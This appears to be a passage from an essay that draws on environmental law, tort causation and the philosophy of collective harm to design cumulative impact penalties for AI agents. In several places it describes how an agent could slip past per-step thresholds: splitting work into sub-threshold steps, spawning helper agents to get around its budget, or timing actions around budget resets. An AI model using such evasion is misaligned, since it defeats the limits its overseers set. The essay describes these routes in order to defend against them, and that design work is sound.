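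The five deposits of $9,000 comply with the first rule because no single day's total exceeds the limit. Whether they break the second depends on why the customer made them. It is legal for a shopkeeper to deposit each day's takings of $9,000, but it is a crime for a customer who had all $45,000 on Monday to spread it over the week to avoid the report. The bank's records of the deposits would be identical in both cases.

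Purpose is hard to prove, and Congress and the courts have disagreed about how much a prosecutor must show. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler paid a casino debt with cheques he had bought at several banks for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the report. In 2019, after complaints from owners of lawful businesses, Congress limited the tax authority's power to seize money for structuring alone.

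A designer could test whether an AI agent is splitting its work to stay under a threshold by removing the threshold. Suppose a penalty ignores any step that fells less than 2% of a wood of 100 trees. If the robot fells one tree per step with the threshold and ten per step without it, it is splitting its work because of the threshold, and the program should add the steps together. The test requires two runs in a simulator and no access to the robot's reasons.

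But the test would not save the wood from a robot whose saw can fell only one tree per step. Like the honest shopkeeper, this robot behaves the same way with or without the threshold, so a rule against deliberate evasion would not stop it, and after 100 steps the trees are gone. Kolt and colleagues caution more generally that legal concepts made for people, such as intent, do not necessarily suit AI systems.

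European Union law has a rule against splitting projects that applies regardless of purpose. An EU directive requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and lets member states use size limits to decide which projects of certain kinds need one. Ireland set limits based on size alone, including a 50-hectare limit for peat extraction.

In *Commission v Ireland* (Case C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was not enough. A small project can have a significant effect in a sensitive place. If authorities ignore the combined effect of several projects of the same kind, all of them may escape assessment even though together they are likely to do significant damage. Member states must therefore prevent anyone from getting round the directive by splitting a project.

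Suppose five neighbours each dig peat from 40 hectares of the same bog. None reaches the Irish limit, but together they dig up 200 hectares. No neighbour has split up a project, so a rule against structuring would not apply. The Court's reasoning does cover them, because it is based on the combined effect on the bog. The current directive also requires authorities deciding whether a project needs an assessment to consider its effects together with those of other existing or approved projects.

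An impact measure could follow the same principle by applying its threshold to the running total of harm to each thing at risk instead of to each step. This requires deciding what counts as one thing. For example, the harms from the five projects are counted together if the unit is the whole bog, but not if it is each field. The directive leaves such decisions to authorities, who can consult maps and find out how the water flows.

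### Many small polluters

Tort law usually applies after someone has acted, unlike the rules so far. Some of its cases involve damage that no single contribution was large enough to cause. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York landowner sued 26 owners of factories and other premises that discharged waste into a creek. Each discharge was so slight that it might not have justified a claim by itself, but together they polluted the water. The court allowed him to seek a single order against all the owners.

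The but-for test gives the wrong answer here. Suppose each of the 26 factories discharges one unit of waste per day, and the water becomes unusable at 20 units. If any one factory had stopped, the creek would still have received 25 units, so no single discharge made the difference between usable and unusable water. An impact measure that registers only whether the water is usable, and compares the real creek with one where a single factory is idle, gives a deviation of zero for every factory. The two robots escaped a penalty in the same way, because each would have finished the other's felling.

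Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the summary of American law quoted earlier for its but-for test, treats each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough without the others. The commentary extends this to acts that are enough only in combination. In its example, three people each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff at the same time, and the force of any two would push it over. No one person's force was necessary or sufficient, but all three people are causes because each belongs to a pair whose combined force was enough and would not have been enough without both members.

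By the same reasoning, each of the 26 discharges is a cause, because each belongs to some group of 20 that was just large enough to foul the creek on its own. A program could apply this test to a group of AI agents without working out all the combinations that the Shapley value requires, as long as the agents' contributions are equal and simply add up. Here it would only have to check that the total reached 20 units. If the contributions were unequal or interacted, it would have to search for such groups.

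Under an exception in Section 36 of the Restatement, someone whose carelessness was only a trivial contribution to such a group is not liable for the harm. For example, a household upstream that adds 0.001 units by rinsing a paintbrush in the creek does not share responsibility with the factories.

The exception resembles a per-step threshold, but the commentary limits it in an important way. It applies only if the harm would have happened without the trivial contribution. Suppose the factories together discharge 19.9995 units and the household's 0.001 takes the total past 20. The household's contribution was then necessary, and its size does not excuse it under section 36. (The household might escape liability on other grounds, for example because rinsing a brush was not careless.)

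The EPA's 2010 exemption lacked this restriction. It covered an eighth factory even if that factory pushed the air over the increment and was therefore a but-for cause of the violation. A designer who wants to ignore trivial effects could follow the Restatement and ignore them only when removing them would not change whether the total exceeds the limit.

The Restatement gives no figure for "trivial". One discharge out of 26 is about 4% of the total. If a court considered 4% trivial, section 36 would excuse all 26 factories and the landowner would have no claim. A court can avoid this by looking at how large the other contributions are. A program with a fixed cut-off of 5% would excuse everyone if there were more than 20 equal polluters.

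The baseline in such cases is the reasonably clean creek the landowner is entitled to, so a new factory can't defend itself by pointing out that the creek was already dirty when it opened. But claims expire after a few years, and under traditional common-law rules, a neighbour who openly pollutes for long enough (20 years in England) may gain a right to continue. The baseline then moves to the polluted state because nobody objected, which gives people a reason to object early.

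### Whose acts, for what purpose, over what period

For each rule, the table lists the baseline, the period, the acts the rule adds together, and the closest feature of an impact penalty for an AI agent. The NEPA row describes the regulations that the government removed in 2025.

| Rule | Baseline | Period | Whose acts | Closest feature of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act increment | air at the first major permit application | never resets | all sources in the area since then | shared impact budget |
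| Endangered Species Act | the species' present condition | as long as the action has effects | everyone's past acts, the present action and likely future non-federal acts | stepwise penalty that rises as less remains |
| NEPA | no action | past, present and foreseeable future | anyone's | impact measured but not penalized (β = 0) |
| Cash reporting | no cash moved | one business day, or unlimited if the purpose is evasion | one person's, including agents' | threshold with a test for splitting |
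| EU environmental assessment | the site without the projects | no fixed limit | all existing or approved projects that add to the effect | threshold applied to the running total |
| Pollution in tort | the owner's entitlement | until the claim expires | everyone whose contribution is more than trivial | joint penalty for a shared result |

Which acts a rule adds together can matter more than the size of its limit. Suppose ten companies each own one robot, and each robot fells one tree a day for ten days in the same wood of 100 trees. No robot exceeds a limit of 15 trees per robot, because each fells ten. The robots together don't exceed a limit of 15 trees per day, because they fell ten a day. A rule against dividing work to avoid a limit doesn't apply either, since nobody did that. The loss of all 100 trees is counted only under a rule that adds up everything done to the wood since the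 first day.

Adding up harm by place has a drawback, because each robot's limit then depends on the other robots. The last company to arrive may have no allowance left, like the eighth factory under a strict reading of the increment. The Clean Air Act allows this and in effect serves applicants in order. A designer might prefer to give every robot a fixed share, but would then have to know in advance how many robots there will be.

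Adding by purpose is useful when effects are split among several agents. If one company sends out ten robots so that each stays below its limit, their common purpose is a reason to treat them as one agent. The cash rules similarly add together deposits that different people make for the same person. Adding by purpose would also catch an agent that builds a helper to get around its own budget, but only if somebody can show why the agent built it.

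Limits that apply over a fixed period have the same problem as budgets that reset, because people can wait for the next period to begin. The one-day period for cash reports works only because the ban on structuring has no such period. An agent's budget could likewise combine a short period for routine accounting with a longer review that looks for activity timed to fall just before and after each reset.

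### What a formula can't copy

Some of these rules do less than their wording suggests. NEPA never required an agency to reject a harmful project. An agency that had studied the loss of 92 hectares of marsh could still approve the road, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly described the Act as purely procedural. The Act relies on publicity, because officials who have to publish the total may find it harder to ignore. The EU directive likewise requires study and public consultation before a decision, but does not itself forbid a project with serious effects. An AI agent that computed its cumulative impact but acted only on its reward would not be restrained unless a person read the figure and could stop the agent.

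Courts also work slowly and after the fact. The salmon case concerned an opinion from 2004, and the court's final judgment came in 2008. Building a dam takes years, so a four-year delay may still leave time to prevent some of the harm. A software agent can take thousands of actions in an afternoon, so a review that slow could come too late to prevent any of it.

The larger difference is discretion. In the salmon case, the Service followed a definite method to a definite answer, and judges rejected it because they saw where a series of such answers would lead. EPA's threshold failed for a similar reason. It produced the same result every time, even when an official could see that the eighth factory would break the cap. A penalty function likewise applies the same calculation to the eighth factory as to the first, unless its designer anticipated the eighth.

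Discretion also has drawbacks. Officials may use it to approve every project that comes before them, and after *Seven County*, American judges are supposed to defer to many of the officials' choices about what to study. Two courts can also disagree on the same question, as the two decisions called *American Rivers* suggest. A program at least applies its rule consistently, and researchers can test it on a million invented cases before anybody uses it.

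EPA's 2014 guidance uses a threshold for routine cases and a full analysis when the remaining margin is smaller than the threshold. An AI agent could work in a similar way. The program would record every small effect and pass the decision to a person once the next effect might exhaust the budget. That person would see the running total and judge a few cases near the limit instead of thousands of small ones.

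## Can each step be acceptable when the whole series is not?

The salmon in the dams case could have died out through decisions that each looked modest. Philosophers have studied the same pattern in the choices of one person, where no statute or other party complicates it. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents the best-known case. The works in this debate are about people, so any comparison with an impact penalty for an AI agent is an inference.

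### The self-torturer

The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000. The current causes no pain at 0 and agony at 1,000, but nobody can feel the difference between neighbouring settings. The person may repeatedly choose to move up one setting for a payment, but can never move back down. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses a version in which each payment is $100,000.

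At every setting, moving up brings more money and no noticeable increase in pain, so accepting seems sensible. After a thousand choices, the person has $100 million but is in unbearable pain, and would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

These preferences are circular, because the person prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. It therefore classes the self-torturer as irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this verdict unsatisfying without an explanation, because most people would accept a large sum for a trace of pain but no sum for a life of agony.

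Comparing one step at a time leads the person to the highest setting because both settings in each comparison include the pain already present. At setting 600, the person compares 601 with 600, so the first 600 increases cancel out. In the same way, a penalty with a stepwise baseline and a per-step threshold lets a robot cut down a whole wood.

Quinn thought most people are in a similar position to the self-torturer. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentions eating, smoking and idleness. One more bite gives pleasure and doesn't visibly change anyone's figure, but a great many bites do.

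Tenenbaum and Raffman add a variant in which the self-torturer forgets every earlier choice, blames the pain on an accident and expects no further offers. This amnesiac also ends in agony, but seems reasonable at every step. The ordinary self-torturer faces the same payments and increases in pain but knows about the series, and so seems unreasonable.

### A stopping point fixed in advance

Quinn answers that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before starting and then keep to it. Someone who planned to stop at setting 25 should stop there, even though setting 26 would bring another $100,000 and feel the same.

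It is hard to explain why keeping to the plan is rational at that moment. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that someone who abandons the plan at 25 has no better reason to stop at 26 or 27, and so can expect to continue to the top and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop before the top, because the top is unbearable. Someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and an acceptable level of pain, and it is hard to see what mistake they made.

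They make the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests picking a number at random from a range that is clearly safe. If the number is 25, stopping at 26 is just as acceptable.

Portmore reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*. He accepts that advancing always satisfies the person's preferences better than not advancing, but argues that this isn't enough to make it what the person ought to do, because some advances fail a further condition.

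### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own answer rests on what they call a *vague project*, which has no definite moment of completion. Writing a book takes many short spells of work, but skipping any one of them would not stop the book from getting written. The writer might prefer to read one more newspaper article instead of working, and doing so once would do no harm, but a writer who gave in to this preference every time would never finish.

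They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. No particular shop is necessary, but someone who has passed six has to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a moment when working is the only way to save the book.

In their view, a vague project, such as writing a book, comes with one requirement and many permissions. Over the whole period, the writer must work often enough to produce an acceptable book. At any single moment, the writer is permitted to work even though reading would be slightly better considered alone. A pattern of choices can then be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

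The self-torturer has two such projects: making a good amount of money and living without much pain. It is rational to stop at any point that achieves both. No such point is best, and the self-torturer doesn't need to choose one beforehand.

This answer treats a single offer differently from a series. In one example, Barry has chronic back pain as bad as a high setting on the self-torturer's dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will worsen his pain imperceptibly, and they will not repeat the offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is permissible for him to accept, and that he probably should, even if a self-torturer in equal pain ought to have stopped already. They hold that any solution should give this result.

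Critics doubt that vagueness explains how each step can be acceptable when the whole series is not. In the *sorites* paradox, adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into a heap, yet enough grains make one. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that their case for revising the theory of rational choice can't succeed if vague projects are only examples of this paradox, and that they fail to show that the self-torturer is anything more. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers the answers based on plans and on vague projects, and finds each incomplete.

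The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have vague projects at all. It objects that wanting to avoid pain is a matter of degree, since less pain is better at every level and nobody is aiming at a blurred line between acceptable and unacceptable amounts. If that is right, each turn of the dial does some harm, however small.

### Denying that every step is harmless

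If each step does some amount of harm, then some steps are mistakes. Suppose each payment is worth 1 point and the agony at the top is as bad as losing 2,000 points. The thousand steps then do an average of 2 points of harm each, so at least one of them must do more harm than its payment is worth.

Where the person should stop depends on how the pain is spread across the steps. If the pain added by each step grows at a constant rate, the 250th step adds just under 1 point of pain and the 251st adds just over 1. Stopping at 250 gives the largest possible net gain, about 125 points. By setting 500, the pain has cancelled everything the person has earned.

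A step can matter even if nobody can feel it, according to an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that Tenenbaum and Raffman report. Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine a trial period in which a person tries the settings in different orders and describes each one many times. Since the person describes the bottom and top settings differently, the frequencies of the descriptions must change somewhere in between. For example, the share of trials in which the person says "moderately painful" instead of "slightly painful" might rise from 3.7% at one setting to 4% at the next. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that the person should expect a little more pain at the higher setting, even if a single comparison reveals no difference.

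Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the person may care only about how the pain feels now, not about how often they would describe it one way or another. They also point out that the argument gives the wrong result for a single offer. With the numbers above, if Barry's back pain is as bad as setting 250, the argument implies that he must refuse $100,000 for one unnoticeable injection, because he would gain and lose as much as the self-torturer.

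The two sides disagree about whether pain and money can be put on one scale and added up. If they can, the arithmetic is sound. Tenenbaum and Raffman's preferred example is someone who accepts money for pain up to a vague limit but won't accept any amount for pain beyond it, and no such scale describes that person.

### The harmless torturers

In chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case in which different people take the steps. Each of a thousand torturers used to torture one victim by turning a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together the turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

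Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. He simplifies this case to one victim and a thousand people who each control one switch. If no single switch changes how the victim feels, consequentialists seem unable to condemn anyone, even though the acts together have a terrible result.

One reply, which Parfit accepted, is that harms can be real even when nobody can perceive them. Kagan agrees that this may be true of some harms but finds it hard to believe about pain, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

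Another reply is to divide the total harm equally, so that each of the thousand people is responsible for a thousandth of it. Kagan rejects this as the wrong way to count, using an example adapted from Parfit. Five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Equal division credits each of them with five lives. The fifth person could then justify joining the group instead of saving one other person who will otherwise die, even though joining saves no additional lives.

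### Expected shares

Kagan's own solution starts with cases in which some act triggers the harm. For example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have done so even if any one customer had stayed away. If they buy exactly 75, the butcher orders three, but would have ordered only two without any one of the purchases.

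A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of the second kind. In that case, 25 more chickens suffer because of the purchase. The expected effect is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the crate makes no difference, since crates of 100 give 1/100 × 100 = 1. If a chicken's suffering counts for 10 points and the meal is worth 2, buying has an expected loss of 8 points, although the purchase most likely changes nothing.

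This expected share depends on what the customer knows, so it can differ from an equal share. Someone with reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day expects to do no harm, and Kagan accepts that his argument then gives no reason against the purchase.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues against the appeal to expected consequences that Kagan and others make. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), one of his arguments is that buffers in the supply chain, such as spare stock, may give a customer good reason to believe that demand is far from any point that would change production. If the chance of triggering an order of 25 chickens is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 25, the expected effect is 0.0025 chickens, worth 0.025 points. This is far less than the 2 points for the meal.

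For pain, Kagan has to show that triggers exist at all. He argues that a series can't go from no pain to agony without at least one step that the victim feels. At setting 0, the victim would say they are not in pain. If each setting felt exactly the same as the one before, they would give the same answer all the way up to 1,000. But at 1,000 they would say they are in pain, so at least one step must feel different.

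The change may be very slight, such as a report of mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Comparing two settings directly may also miss a difference that appears when each is compared with a distant third. For example, settings 66 and 67 might seem identical side by side, yet 66 might feel like setting 0 while 67 does not.

The same calculation applies to the switches. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 switches each add 20 units of pain, the rest add none, and nobody knows which are which. Each person has a 5% chance of adding 20 units, so each person's expected share is 1 unit. These shares sum to 1,000 units, which is the victim's total pain.

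### Nefsky's replies

Nefsky's central reply to Kagan, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), is that a small change in the cause of a harm doesn't have to change the harm. In the later *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she gives the example of one person's emissions, which might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse. Kagan's argument shows that the victim's answers must change somewhere. But if "in pain" has no sharp boundary, the changed answer might reflect only how the victim applies a vague word, and the settings on either side of the change might feel the same. Kagan anticipated this objection and replied that a spontaneous report of how something feels is evidence of how it feels.

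*What Is the Point of Helping?* supports Nefsky's position in a case about benefits, which also comes from Parfit. Many people could each give a little water to a large number of wounded people. No single contribution noticeably relieves anyone's suffering, but if nobody contributes, the wounded go on suffering.

The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the expected-share answer by arguing that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases. This fits a fish population well. Even if no particular fish is the one that makes the catch too large, each fish taken may leave the population slightly less able to recover.

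In a later paper, Nefsky raises a problem that remains even if expected shares exist. Ms. Lavish has a heated indoor pool, flies often and takes her large car out for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat, travels by bicycle and public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If one of Green's drives and one of Lavish's produce the same emissions and enjoyment, they have the same expected harm and benefit, so judging each drive by its expected effects makes either both wrong or neither. Nefsky thinks that Lavish's way of life is clearly wrong and Green's occasional drive is clearly permissible, and no penalty on each drive can match both judgments.

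### Limits on risk

Some small steps add a chance of harm rather than a small amount of harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of smoking. One hypothesis is that each cigarette does a little lung damage that accumulates, and another is that each has a small independent chance of causing the mutation that leads to cancer. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, someone who smoked 20 a day for 30 years would smoke 219,000 cigarettes and have an 89% chance of cancer.

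On the second hypothesis, every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk. A person with stable preferences who weighs pleasure against expected harm should therefore smoke all of them or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this is too strict, since smoking a few and then quitting also seems reasonable. They say the same about speeding slightly when late for a meeting, which the standard theory allows only for someone willing to do it on every similar occasion.

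A limit on the risk of each act doesn't solve the problem either. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) considers a rule that forbids killing an innocent person whatever the benefit. Since people are rarely certain who is innocent, the rule needs a limit on the acceptable risk of killing one. In the paper's example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a group of people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill, and forbidden if the skier is innocent.

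Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier independently has a 3% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591

or 5.91%, which is over the limit. The rule permits shooting the first skier and permits shooting the second, but forbids shooting both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that such a rule limits the risk of wronging each skier separately, and neither risk is above 3%. Adding the two risks together treats the skiers as parts of a group, which someone who believes in absolute rights has no reason to do. On this view, shooting both is permissible.

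The reply works because the two risks concern different people. If someone exposes the same person to two independent 3% risks of death, that person's total risk is 5.91%, so a limit on the risk to each person has to count earlier acts.

### Ignoring tiny risks

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, criticise a more common rule, which allows people to ignore any risk below a set size. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and an act exposes each of a million people to an independent 0.9 in a million chance of death. Every one of these risks is below the threshold. The chance that somebody dies is

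1 − (1 − 0.0000009)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

so the rule ignores a 59% chance of a death.

The rule's verdict on the same act depends on how we divide the outcomes. "Ann dies" and "Bob dies" are each too improbable to count, while "somebody dies" is more likely than not. The rule can even leave out a certain death, as with the poison that kills one random person in a large city.

The obvious fix is to group all the deaths together before applying the threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary people lack the information and time to do this. People would have to identify every tiny risk and work out how the risks combine, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

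Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, defends a more careful version of the threshold. He argues that in any decision some probability is small enough to ignore, but he doesn't require it to be the same in every decision. A person deciding about the million people could use a threshold far below one in a million. However, they would only know to set it that low if they noticed that there were a million risks.

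Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* describes a version that doesn't depend on how outcomes are divided. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, where the total probability is below the threshold. For the million people, with outcomes ranked by the number of deaths, a threshold of one in a million excludes only the chance of nine or more deaths, which is about 0.5 in a million. The 59% chance of at least one death counts in full.

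This fixes the rule only for a single act. If the million risks come from a million separate decisions, each decision has a 0.9 in a million chance of a bad outcome, and a person following the rule ignores it every time. The person would have to apply the rule once to the whole series, which is the same problem the self-torturer has.

### What the answers would require of a penalty

The table applies four rules to the dial and smoking examples, using the invented figures above. The end counts as acceptable if it is better than the start, for the dial, or if the total risk is at most 5%, for smoking.

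| Rule | Where the dial stops | How many cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any step that is too small | 1,000 | all 219,000 |
| Charge each step its expected harm | 250 | all or none |
| Accept any plan with an acceptable end | anywhere from 1 to 499 | any number up to 5,129 |
| Fix a stopping point in advance | at the chosen setting | the chosen number |

An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards and penalties has the single scale that Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt people have. It faces the self-torturer's problem only if its designer rounds small effects down to zero. A penalty on expected harm would avoid this rounding because it would multiply each possible harm by the change in its probability, however small, and add up the results.

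The agent mainly needs a good model of where the triggers are. An agent that wrongly believes there is a large buffer would assign its act almost no penalty, as Budolfson's customer does. If several agents each correctly predict that the others will cause the harm anyway, they would all assign their own acts no penalty. A constant penalty for each act also has the fault that Nefsky finds in the case of Green and Lavish, since the first act gets the same penalty as the thousandth.

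Judging whole plans corrects that fault, because Lavish's total is large and Green's is small. But the program would have to compare the end of the plan with a fixed baseline, which would bring back the incentives for interference or offsetting. The benefit is that comparison with a fixed baseline can reveal a difference that comparison between neighbouring states misses, as Kagan's settings 66 and 67 show. Tenenbaum and Raffman's version would be harder to build because it evaluates the series but not any particular step, and an agent choosing its next action needs to know whether to take that step.

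A stopping point fixed in advance is the easiest to turn into a rule, because it amounts to an impact budget. The program has to keep track of how much the agent has used, which the amnesiac self-torturer can't do. For risks, it can subtract each one from the budget, because the sum of the risks is never smaller than the chance that at least one of them comes about, even if they aren't independent. Two independent risks of 3% use up 6%, slightly more than the 5.91% chance that at least one comes about. With a budget of 5%, the program permits whichever act comes first and refuses the other.

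The designer also has to decide what the budget covers. If each person has a separate budget of one in a million, the act that puts a million people at risk is still permitted. Under a single budget for all deaths, the act would count as 0.9, which is over the limit, so it would not be permitted.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection to fixed plans has less force for a program than for a person. They expect a rational person who goes past 25 to stop soon afterwards, because that person still cares how the series ends. An agent whose penalty ignores small steps has nothing in its reward to make it stop at 26. If its designer lets it pass the limit because one more step is harmless, the same reason will apply at 27.
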